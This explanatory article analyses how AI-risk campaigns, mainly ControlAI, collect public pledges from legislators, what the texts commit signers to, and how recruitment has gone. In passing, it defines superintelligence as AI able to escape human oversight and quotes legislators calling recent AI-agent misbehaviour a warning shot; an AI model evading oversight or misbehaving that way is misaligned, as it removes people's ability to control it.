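# Public pledges by politicians as a lever in AI risk campaigns

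## What a political pledge is and why AI risk campaigns collect them

A political pledge is a politician's public, named commitment to a position or an action. An outside group, the organiser, writes the text, collects the signatures and sometimes polices compliance. American anti-tax campaigners have collected pledges since the 1980s, and British students, climate groups and opponents of nuclear weapons have used them too. More recently, groups that fear humans will lose control of AI have begun asking legislators and candidates to sign texts about superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human abilities across most domains), binding regulation or a pause in development.

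ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, runs one such campaign in Britain. Its staff write, usually without an introduction, to members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and offer a briefing of about 45 minutes. In the meetings García Martínez (2025) describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the adviser hands over a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI and explains that its signatories include leading scientists and the heads of the companies building the technology. The adviser then explains how AI systems are trained and why their developers understand them poorly, and ends by asking the parliamentarian to support ControlAI's campaign statement in public. About one in three of the parliamentarians García Martínez met up to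 May 2025 agreed. ControlAI added their names to the web page that carries its *Campaign Statement*, and other MPs and peers can email to have their "name and face" added.

The new supporter has endorsed a view of the risk and a call for binding regulation. They have made no promise about any vote.

### Kinds of commitment

Most requests organisers make of politicians fall into six kinds. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, based on how much signing limits what the politician can do afterwards.

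| Commitment | What the politician does | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of support | Lets an organiser list their name under a text that endorses a view or policy | Little short of a public change of mind |
| Open letter | Signs a text, often alongside scientists and celebrities, that calls for a particular step | Opposing that step |
| Early day motion | Adds their name, in the official record, to a Commons motion that MPs will almost certainly never debate | Opposing what the motion calls for |
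| Cosponsorship | Formally adds their name to another member's bill or amendment | Withdrawing the name, or voting against the text |
| Promise to vote a certain way | Says in advance how they will vote on a given question | One recorded vote |
| Promise to refuse money | Undertakes to take no donations from a named industry | One donation in the published accounts |

A promise to refuse money comes last because it takes effect on the day of signing. A promise about a vote may never be tested, since the vote may never happen. Outsiders can check whether a politician kept either kind of promise, which is hard to do with a statement of support.

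The six would fall in a different order if ranked by how hard they are to sign. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places its statement towards the hard end and the early day motion at the easy end. (lgonza and the post's co-author belong to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.) This ranking has some support. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that when ControlAI first showed its draft to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign a text with the word "extinction" in it. But ControlAI's statement, though awkward to sign, demands very little of the signer afterwards.

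Some politicians make several of these commitments, one after another. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, is on ControlAI's list. In his LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he wrote that he had also signed an open letter proposing an international ban on superintelligence. In 2026 he tabled an amendment, which 11 MPs cosponsored, and then a bill.

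### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* explains the reasoning behind the list and sets out two steps. The first is to design policies: a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research, and a licensing system for advanced AI. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and convince each of them to take a stance on those policies.

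Supporters are then meant to speak publicly, secure debates, table amendments and introduce ControlAI's draft bill. Countries would legislate one by one, and a coalition of them would negotiate an international prohibition. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, compares this prohibition to existing agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons (Andrea, 2026). In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that this budget would give ControlAI a concrete chance of achieving the prohibition within a few years.

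ControlAI asks politicians for a public signature, although private agreement after a briefing would be easier to get, for two reasons. The first is that parliamentarians are polite. García Martínez observes that they will not tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time, so the organiser looks for something more tangible than thanks. The second is what García Martínez calls common knowledge. An MP who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a public list lets that MP see which colleagues share the worry and are willing to admit it.

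The plan can fail if lawmakers ignore the email or decline to sign, or if they sign and then do nothing more. By May 2026, according to lgonza, 125 parliamentarians had signed, while the briefings had led to 20 public statements on extinction risk. Campaigns can also lose signers. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the comparison campaigns, fell from a peak of more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

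A larger difficulty is that most signatories are not in government. lgonza counted at least 530 documented meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against roughly one for ControlAI. lgonza fairly cautions that ministers are industry's main target, while ControlAI rarely approaches them, but ministers decide what becomes law. A British law would also not reach laboratories abroad. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords and leads the campaign there, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models. Sobel concedes in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill may not deliver an international agreement on its own, but he expects it to make the government face the threat.

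### Bills in Westminster and Washington

The value of a politician's signature depends on their power to act on the pledge. In the UK, most laws begin as government bills. A department drafts the bill, ministers schedule it in a Commons timetable they largely control, and the whips, who tell a party's legislators how to vote, assemble the majority.

A backbencher, an MP with no government or opposition front-bench post, can introduce only a private member's bill. The Commons sets aside 13 Fridays a session for these bills, and a few determined opponents can use up a bill's time by talking. Few succeed, which Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* attributes to the shortage of parliamentary time and the lack of government support. Members often introduce such bills anyway to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign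 group* (2026) notes, and a bill can do that even with no prospect of passing.

Backbenchers can also propose an amendment to a government bill or ask for a debate. Ministers have already found time for the bill, so an amendment doesn't need its own, but it still needs a majority, which the whips usually control. A short debate is easier to get and obliges a minister to reply, but it changes no law. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a listed supporter, used one in January 2026 to ask the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence, and he opened by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

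Unlike the British government, the US president cannot introduce bills, so even a bill drafted in the White House needs a member of Congress to sponsor it. Other members can cosponsor it. Committee chairs and the leaders of the majority party decide which bills get a hearing and a vote, both chambers must pass the same text, and the president may veto it. Most bills never leave committee. Still, an ordinary member of Congress can write a law without the executive's backing, which a British backbencher seldom manages. American party leaders also have less control over their members, who win their own primaries and raise much of their own money. A member's promise about a vote therefore does more to determine that vote in Congress than in the British Parliament, where party whips usually decide how members vote.

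### Cheap talk and credible commitment

A signature is useful to an organiser if it reveals something about the signer or changes what the signer will do. Economists would treat the first condition as a question about cheap talk, their term for statements that a speaker can make and abandon without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) contains the standard result.

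In the simplest version of their model, a sender knows a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender gives a receiver a free message about it, and the receiver then chooses an action. The receiver would like the action to equal θ. The sender would like it to equal θ + b, so b measures how far their interests diverge, and each loses the square of the distance from their own ideal. Crawford and Sobel proved that whenever b is above zero, the sender cannot credibly convey θ exactly. The most a message can do is place θ in one of N intervals, where

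2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When sending a message has no direct consequences for the sender, the message conveys less information the further the sender's interests are from the receiver's. If this gap, b, is 0.1, the message can distinguish at most two intervals (N = 2), divided at 0.3. If b is 0.25 or more, only one interval is left and the message carries no information.

Now let θ be the strength of an MP's commitment to regulating AI, and let the action be the credit a campaign gives in return, such as praise, publicity or a good word to worried constituents. Suppose the MP wants slightly more credit than the commitment deserves, so that b = 0.1. The organiser can still believe an MP who says "I support you", but every MP with θ between 0.3 and 1 says this and signs the same pledge, so the organiser can't tell lukewarm supporters from devoted ones.

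Signing ControlAI's statement probably always carried some risk. García Martínez reports that the first supporters saw more risk in taking a stance, while later ones were reassured by seeing trusted colleagues on the list. If that is right, new signatures give the organiser less information about the signers' convictions as the list grows.

A credible commitment is one that the politician will still find it better to keep when the moment comes to break it. Sincerity on the day of signing does not guarantee this, because the pressures on the day of the vote may be quite different. A simple rule describes the choice. A signer keeps a pledge when

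G < V + S + C,

where G is the gain from breaking it, V is voter punishment (the support lost because voters learn of the breach), S is whatever sanction the organiser can impose, and C is the signer's own cost in conviction and reputation.

Party pressure raises G. A backbencher hoping for a ministerial job gains more by following the whip than one about to retire, and may break a promise the other would keep. V depends on voters noticing a breach, so it is close to zero when the text is too loose for anyone to say what a breach would be. S ranges from removing the signer's name from a web page to running a well-funded campaign against them at the next election. With a statement of support, V and S are both small, so the deterrent to breaking it is mostly C.

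If a politician's convictions alone outweigh what they would gain by voting against the pledge, they would have voted the same way without signing. If the gain outweighs both their convictions and their fear of the voters, the organiser or embarrassment, they break the pledge. Signing changes the vote only when their convictions would not have been enough alone but are enough when combined with that fear.

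### Selection and binding

Signers may vote differently from non-signers for two reasons. Politicians who already agreed with the pledge may be the ones who signed it (the selection effect), and signing may itself change how a politician later acts (the binding effect).

In a hypothetical legislature of 200 members voting on an AI bill, 40 are already convinced, and 90% of them will vote for it. Of the other 160, 20% will. An organiser collects 40 signatures, 30 from the convinced members and 10 from the rest. If signing has no effect on anyone, the signers cast 29 votes for the bill out of 40, or 73%, while the non-signers cast 39 out of 160, or 24%. The organiser can truthfully announce that signers were three times as likely to support the bill, but the whole gap exists because members who were already convinced were more likely to sign.

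Now suppose signing does bind, and raises support among the 10 unconvinced signers from 20% to 50%. Total support among signers rises by three votes, from 29 to 32, or 80% of signers. The gap between signers and non-signers would be 56 percentage points, but 48 of those points would exist even if signing had no effect.

Comparing the votes of signers and non-signers doesn't separate the effect of a pledge from the views signers already held. A researcher could better separate them by comparing the same politician's votes before and after signing, or by comparing signers with non-signers who had held the same views. The best test would be for an organiser to choose at random whom to ask, but few campaigns would agree to avoid asking half the legislature.

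Lord Fairfax of Cameron is a likely case of selection. He is on ControlAI's list, and when he opened a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, he thanked the group for help with his speech, which urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil. But he told the House, in the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), that he had first spoken about the subject as a hereditary peer in his twenties, and again two years before this debate. Both speeches came before ControlAI began its briefings in late 2024. His concern therefore predates the campaign's briefings, though the campaign may have sharpened his arguments and helped him choose when to speak.

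Other supporters were new to the subject. Andrea reports that ControlAI often meets lawmakers who had never heard of the risk and who leave supporting the campaign. If one of them later speaks in a debate, the briefing may well have persuaded them to. The signature had a binding effect only if the lawmaker would have stayed silent after the same briefing without signing. lgonza credits ControlAI as the major contributor to parliamentarians' speaking out, but admits that nobody knows how many would have reached similar views without it. A signature may also influence people other than the signer. García Martínez writes that once the list had 40 to 50 names, supporters began making introductions and meetings became easier to secure. That could happen even if signing never changed how any signer voted.

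## What the AI pledges say and what they commit a signatory to

A politician who signs a pledge commits only to what its text says, and the texts that AI campaigns circulate differ a good deal. A test from research on election promises helps to compare them. Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) examined over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed a party to a specific action or outcome and an observer could clearly determine whether that had occurred. By this test, "We will hire 5,000 teachers by 2029" is a pledge, but "We will improve schools" is not, because nobody can say when schools have improved enough.

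The test suits parties, which can promise outcomes because they may end up in government. A single legislator can rarely deliver an outcome, so with the AI texts it also matters who has to act. If an MP signs a text saying that the country should negotiate a treaty, outsiders can check whether negotiations have opened. But they can't check whether the MP has kept a promise, because the MP didn't promise to do anything.

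### ControlAI's statements

The UK statement has four sentences. In the first, ControlAI reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The next two contrast specialised AI, which helps growth and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". Only the last is about policy: the UK can secure the benefits and mitigate the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

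That promise comes from the 2024 manifesto of Labour, now in government, which committed the party to binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Signers are therefore endorsing a promise that somebody else made. Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, is in effect asking his opponents to keep their word. The list also includes members of the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly, who can't vote on bills at Westminster. The statement doesn't include a deadline, a bill or a ban.

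ControlAI's text for Canada is more demanding. Signers agree that protecting Canadians from superintelligence "must be a national security priority" and that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. "Trust but verify" comes from Cold War arms control and implies inspections. The policy is much more specific than "binding regulation", but the federal government would have to do the negotiating, and the text again sets no deadline.

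The Canadian statement, unlike the British one, defines superintelligent AI: systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Because this definition is based on the damage a system could do, it is hard to apply to an unfinished one. A signer could support the prohibition and still deny that it covers any particular company's next model.

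In one of the 13 entries on the Canadian list, Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs candidates only in Quebec. This gives the campaign a whole parliamentary group at once, but it is unclear how far each member has personally committed to the text. A Bloc MP who later opposed a prohibition could say that they had never signed anything.

The German statement is almost a copy of the Canadian one. In the English version, ControlAI changed "Canadians" to "Germans" but left in the sentence that begins "Canada should negotiate". Matthias David Mieves, its one listed supporter, has therefore literally endorsed negotiation by Canada. ControlAI presumably meant Germany, and nobody would hold Mieves to the mistake. An organiser that expected to enforce the wording would have had more reason to catch the mistake.

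In the United States, ControlAI has helped constituents send more than 195,000 messages urging their elected officials to support legislation that prohibits the development of superintelligence. This is a stronger request than anything in the British statement, because constituents are asking officials to support a law. But an official who receives a message isn't committed to anything, and it would lead to a pledge only if a member of Congress replied with a public promise to vote for such a bill.

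### Declarations and questionnaires

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is far broader. Its 33 principles range from mandatory off-switches to a ban on legal personhood for AI. The count comes from *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*, a press release from the Future of Life Institute, one of the non-profits behind the declaration. Under the superintelligence clause, governments would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

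Few of its endorsers hold elected office. Most are organisations, academics, campaigners and private citizens. The politicians include Konstantine Anthony, a city councillor in Burbank, California; Jeff Denham, who left the US House of Representatives in 2019; and Joseph Thornton, a candidate for the Florida House. Even if Anthony fully agrees with the clause, a city council cannot prohibit superintelligence. The two conditions for lifting the ban would also be hard to check, because they give no figure for how many scientists or voters must agree. A legislator who had signed could vote to end a prohibition and claim that the conditions had been met.

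Questionnaires work differently because candidates write their own answers. Public First Action, a bipartisan non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, sends one to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), it covers transparency, child protection, effects on workers, national security risks, whistleblowers, and how to divide regulation between federal and state governments. A candidate might write that whistleblowers deserve protection, or promise to cosponsor a specific bill to protect them. Only the promise would pass the researchers' test, and voters could hold the candidate to it only if someone published it.

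A questionnaire can separate lukewarm candidates from committed ones better than a single text that everybody signs, because the answers vary. But it also gives candidates a reason to exaggerate. Public First Action has ties to three political action committees, one supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one bipartisan. It had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A candidate who hopes for some of that support will want to appear keener on regulation than they are. In the cheap-talk model, this widens the gap b between the sender's interests and the receiver's, so the organiser can learn less from the answer.

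| Text | Who must act | What they must do | By when | Could an outsider tell if a signer broke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's UK statement | The UK government | Introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems | No date | Only if the signer publicly rejected binding regulation altogether |
| ControlAI's Canadian statement | The Canadian government | Negotiate an international prohibition of superintelligence, with verification | No date | Yes, if the signer opposed such a negotiation; not if they merely did nothing |
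| ControlAI's German statement | Canada, as printed in English; presumably Germany | The same | No date | As for Canada, once somebody corrects the text |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, superintelligence clause | Governments, by implication | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | No start date | Yes, if the signer opposed any prohibition; hardly, if they voted to lift one |
| Public First Action's questionnaire | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer | Only if the answer is specific and public |

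None of the three ControlAI statements counts as a commitment by the signer under the researchers' test. They are statements of support, so a signer who never mentions AI again has not broken them. The AI Pact, an August 2026 pledge for US candidates, consists of five promises made by the candidate, which makes clear who has to act. Each promise still has to pass the test separately, since a signer could keep four and break the fifth.

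### Does a vote against a ban break a signer's word?

An MP on ControlAI's UK list might vote against a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. MPs would face roughly that choice if Alex Sobel's bill ever came to a vote.

A critic could fairly accuse the MP of breaking their word. The MP agreed in public that superintelligent systems would compromise national security, then voted to leave companies free to build them. A legal ban is a kind of binding regulation, and superintelligence would surely count among the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI's published plan includes a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, so the MP could also have found out what the organiser wanted. ControlAI describes its British supporters as a coalition "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat", and people would normally expect a politician who recognises such a threat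 to act on it.

The MP can reasonably reply that the statement uses the word "regulation" but never "ban". Parliament could regulate the most powerful systems by licensing developers or requiring safety tests, and the MP may sincerely believe that licensing would work better than a prohibition that stops at the British border. The signers also endorsed the government keeping its own promise, not a backbencher's bill. ControlAI itself treats the bill as a separate request, so an MP can sign the statement and decline to champion the bill. Further down the same web page, it tells parliamentarians that it has a full draft bill and invites them to get in touch if they would like to champion it.

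The text supports both readings. "Binding regulation" could mean anything from a duty to report accidents to a prohibition, and the claim that the UK *can* mitigate the risks by regulating does not commit anyone to a particular way of doing it. Even a vote against a government bill to license AI developers would not clearly break the pledge, because the MP could call the bill too weak or badly drafted. The clearest breach would be a speech arguing that powerful AI needs no binding rules.

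The Canadian text constrains signatories more. An MP who signed it would contradict it by opposing a motion that called for negotiations on a prohibition. The same MP could still vote against a purely domestic ban, arguing that they had endorsed an international one.

A checkable version of the British statement might read: "Before the next general election, I will vote at second reading for any bill that prohibits the development of superintelligence, as defined in ControlAI's draft bill." Second reading is the first vote on a bill's general principles. This version requires the signer to act, fixes the definition and sets a deadline, and if MPs force a division, the official record will show how each of them voted. But fewer politicians would sign it. Members of the devolved legislatures could not, some MPs would refuse to commit to bills they had not read, and others would not risk a quarrel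 with their whips. Those who did sign might never face the vote, since few private members' bills get that far.

### What voters regard as a promise

Voters define promises differently from researchers. *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?* (2021) reports three conjoint experiments on representative samples in the United States, Britain and Denmark, with about 6,000 respondents in total. Respondents saw political statements that varied at random in who made them, how the speaker phrased the commitment, what policy they concerned and whether they included a quantity. Researchers then estimated how much each feature affected respondents' judgement.

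Across the experiments, respondents consistently regarded a statement as a promise if it was sincere and realistic, regardless of who made it or whether anyone could check it. For a researcher, a specific figure such as 5,000 teachers turns a vague aspiration into a pledge, but these results suggest it would have little effect on whether an ordinary voter sees the statement as a promise.

This is mildly encouraging for organisers with loosely worded texts. Constituents might see an MP's support for the UK statement as a promise if the MP seemed to mean it and regulation seemed achievable, even though the text fails the researchers' test. The Canadian statement is more precise but could seem less realistic, because a prohibition needs other governments to agree, including those of the United States and China. Both inferences are tentative, because the experiments dealt with election pledges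 and voters may see a name on a campaign group's web page differently.

The other main finding was that respondents were unwilling to hold their own party accountable for a statement, even when they considered it an election pledge. Party loyalty probably explains much of this. A voter who prefers a party's policies on tax and health would lose a lot by abandoning it over one broken promise. Loyal voters may also decide that the promise wasn't broken. Bonilla (2024), in *The Influence of Partisanship on Assessments of Promise Fulfillment and Accountability*, draws on theories of motivated reasoning, in which partisanship shapes how people process information. A text that supports two readings makes it easier for loyal voters to excuse a broken promise, because they can choose the reading that favours their party.

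Voters are also more accepting of an unfulfilled pledge when features of the party or the coalition stood in its way. *Election Pledges in Multiparty Governments* (Ylisalo, Matthieß and colleagues, 2025) found this in experiments in Finland and Germany, regardless of what people thought of the pledge itself. If voters treat foreign governments as they treat coalition partners, a signer of the Canadian statement would have a good excuse if no other government agreed to negotiate.

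An organiser therefore can't rely on precise wording to make voters punish a signer who breaks the pledge. Precise wording may still be useful because it lets the organiser, a journalist or an election opponent identify and publicise a breach. If the wording is vague, even the organiser may be unsure whether the signer has broken the pledge.

### Breadth and strength

The AI Pact's organisers call their text a "floor", a minimum that every signer accepts and any signer can exceed. This is the usual defence of weak wording, and it has considerable merit.

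A strongly worded pledge may attract no signatories. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler proposed a pledge for candidates against harmful uses of AI in politics. No candidate had taken it when GZERO Media's *I pledge allegiance against AI* described the idea. The wording may not have been the only reason, since a candidate who gives up a campaign tool while opponents keep it is at a disadvantage, and a columnist has no members to mobilise. An unsigned pledge binds no one, and it may suggest to other politicians that the cause has no support.

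Weak wording can also bring together people who agree on little else. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both back the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Politicians in both parties can see from such a list that they would not be signing alone. Some endorsers still wanted flexibility. The Project Liberty Institute signed "in strong support" of the vision but added that some provisions, including those on liability, would need elaboration. The institute might not have signed if the text had spelled out a liability regime.

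Loose wording also stays relevant for longer. A promise to vote for a named bill lapses with the bill, and AI changes fast enough to make a technical definition obsolete within one parliamentary term. An MP who endorsed "binding regulation" in 2025 can still apply the phrase to the most powerful systems of 2028.

The case against weak wording is that neither voters nor the organiser can punish a breach they can't identify, so the organiser gets a long list of signatories who will do roughly what they would have done anyway.

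The average number of votes a pledge changes is the number of signers multiplied by the chance that signing changes each one's vote. Suppose 120 politicians sign a weak text that has a 1% chance of changing each signer's vote, and 15 sign a strong text that has a 10% chance. On average, the weak text changes 1.2 votes and the strong text changes 1.5. Because the weak text has eight times as many signers, the strong one does better only if it is more than eight times as likely to change each signer's vote. Nobody has measured this probability for any AI pledge. This calculation also leaves out the influence a long list may have on politicians who haven't signed, which favours the weak text.

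Research on climate policy gives some support for precise wording. Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) argue that emissions targets give voters a benchmark that is easy to interpret, which helps them tell politicians who keep to a target from those who abandon it. In US survey experiments, candidates who played down climate pledges appeared to risk losing support. This is compatible with *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?*, because voters may recognise a promise without a number but still need a number to notice when a politician has abandoned the promise. A limit on the computing power used to train a model might serve as a comparable benchmark for AI, but none of ControlAI's three statements contains one.

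A pledge meant as a minimum can also become the most a politician does, because a signatory under pressure from worried constituents can point to the signature as proof of having acted. A signature is weaker evidence of support for regulation than a record of legislation. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on the most advanced AI systems issued their own text, New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), in which they called recent misbehaviour by AI agents "a warning shot". Their support for regulation was already clear because they had steered it into law.

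Voters do not seem to be the reason for the weak wording. The organisers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration published a poll of 1,004 likely US voters alongside it, in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The result deserves some caution because the poll is the campaign's own and people can agree with a survey question without giving anything up. But it suggests that a politician who hesitates over a stronger text is worried about something else, such as their party leadership, donors or being tied to a bill they haven't seen.

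Organisers can strengthen a pledge without asking signers to commit to vote for a bill they haven't seen, by having them promise something about their own conduct. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, has urged politicians to pledge not to take "AI money", according to Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal*. A candidate can keep that promise without needing anyone else to act. The organiser would still have to define "AI money", which could include a super PAC funded by AI investors, a donation from a chipmaker's chief executive, or fifty dollars from an engineer at an AI company.

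Campaigns can also ask for more than one level of commitment. ControlAI already does this in a modest way on its UK page, where it seeks many signatories for the statement and a few parliamentarians to champion the bill. The statement can stay broad, while the request for champions identifies supporters willing to take a greater risk. A campaign could add a level between the two by asking MPs to promise to vote for the bill without having to introduce it.

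## How campaigns collect signatures

ControlAI collects signatures one politician at a time, starting with a cold email and ending with a draft bill. Politicians drop out at every step, so the published total depends on who answered the email and agreed to meet, as well as on who found the argument persuasive.

### From cold email to draft bill

García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI. This was slow and reached few people, so ControlAI's advisers wrote to the rest as well. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so an unanswered email is rarely a refusal and the advisers keep writing. García Martínez reports that nobody has been angry about the follow-up emails and that some parliamentarians were grateful. At the end of a meeting, the adviser asks which colleagues might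 be interested, and requests an introduction if one of them is hard to reach.

Two advisers usually attend the briefing. García Martínez estimated in May 2025 that 80 to 85% of parliamentarians knew AI mainly from using a chatbot for basic tasks, so the advisers avoid jargon and keep to a few points that a politician can repeat to colleagues and constituents. They bring newspaper articles and a poll that ControlAI conducted with YouGov, in which 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release, and then they ask the politician to sign.

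ControlAI sometimes announces a supporter after adding their name to its public list, and a running total gives the campaign something to publicise. On 11 November 2025, ControlAI (2025) posted that Lord Goldsmith was its 90th supporter, less than a week after announcing that it had 85.

The last step is to ask for action. One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do about the problem, and García Martínez has since raised next steps earlier in the conversation. The easiest action is to say something in public. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who sits in the Lords and is on the list, did so in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank. Browne (2026) argued that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. The most demanding action is to introduce a bill. Out-Law reports that ControlAI drafted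 Alex Sobel's bill.

Some politicians will go further than the original statement. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is almost as many as had signed the much weaker statement at Westminster, although the two groups may overlap only in part. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

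### The British count

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signers in the UK. According to lgonza, 93 of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time advisers, in an organisation of 9 to 15 people, did the parliamentary work and held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed.

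These figures imply that many signers were not persuaded in a meeting. Even if each of the 160 meetings had been with a different person, a rate of 48.5% would yield about 78 signatures, some 47 fewer than the total. lgonza's conversion rate excludes politicians who signed by email or before their meeting started, and the remaining signers presumably signed in one of those ways. An estimated five to ten of them signed because of constituents' emails, and others may have signed because a colleague had.

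The conversion rate also leaves out everyone who ignored ControlAI's emails, and ControlAI has not published how many people it contacted. A politician who accepts a 45-minute briefing on extinction risk is probably more open to the idea than one who ignores the invitation, so fewer than half of the politicians who have not yet replied would probably sign, even if they eventually replied.

In May 2025 the rate was about one in three. It may have risen because the advisers improved their pitch or because the list reassured newcomers. The advisers may also have met more sympathetic people once supporters began making introductions, which would raise the rate even if the briefing was no more persuasive.

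García Martínez describes recruitment as slow up to about ten supporters, steady up to 40 or 50, and "non-linear" after that. The published totals partly fit this pattern. By mid-May 2025, one in three of the 70 or so parliamentarians briefed had signed, or roughly 25. ControlAI had 85 signers by early November, a gain of about ten a month, and more than 100 by 9 December (Hersey, 2025, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*). But going from 100 to 125 took almost five months, or about five signers a month. On 30 July, Ahmed still put the total at "more than 125", and ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, gives the same figure, the latest available.

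Recruitment sped up during 2025 and slowed in 2026. The most receptive politicians may have already signed. The advisers may also have had less time to recruit because they were working with existing supporters on debates, an amendment and a bill. If that is the reason, the slowdown need not worry ControlAI, since the list was only a step towards legislation.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

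ControlAI has since used the same method abroad. According to its home page, it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers across four countries.

In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza, and a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. ControlAI claims more than 30 Canadian supporters, but its Canadian list has only 13 entries. The difference is probably due to a single entry signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in the 2025 election. The total appears to count every Bloc MP as a supporter.

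Germany also has one staff member, and the German page names one supporter. Andrea reports that the combined number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to more than 100 in the first months of 2026. Most of these must have been Canadian, so Germany is weak evidence that the method transfers to other countries.

In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. Its advisers meet fewer politicians in person there than in Britain, where 126 of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings were with a parliamentarian and the other 14 were with staffers alone. ControlAI does not publish a list of American signers.

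Donors can get past the staff in Washington more easily. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation randomly chose which offices to tell that the visitors were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told. ControlAI presents itself in Congress as a strictly non-partisan source of information, so it should expect to spend most of its time there with junior staff, who can pass on a briefing but can't sign a pledge.

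### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's British recruitment with eight other campaigns in May 2026. The table gives their figures, with a monthly rate calculated from them.

| Campaign | Who signed | Period | What they signed or joined | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 MPs, peers and devolved members | 16 months | Statement on superintelligence | 7.8 |
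| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | Support for a climate and nature bill | 3.7 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Early day motion for a climate law | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | Call for a referendum on EU membership | 7.3 |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Broad environmental principles | 0.7 |
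| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | Open letters against net zero policies | 1.4 |
| Results UK | More than 375 MPs and peers | 40 years | Membership of parliamentary groups on development | 0.8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Online pledge on Palestinian rights | 576 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Voter pledge | Not comparable |

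lgonza concludes that ControlAI is among the fastest and most efficient of the nine. ControlAI does recruit at about twice the rate of Zero Hour, which lgonza considers its closest equivalent:

ControlAI: 125 ÷ 16 = 7.8 a month

Zero Hour: 246 ÷ 66 = 3.7 a month

The Big Ask: 412 ÷ 42 = 9.8 a month

But the first figure includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, the second includes peers, and the third covers only MPs. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited about 46 in 16 months and Zero Hour 192 in 66 months, or 2.9 a month each. ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour comes entirely from the Lords and the devolved legislatures.

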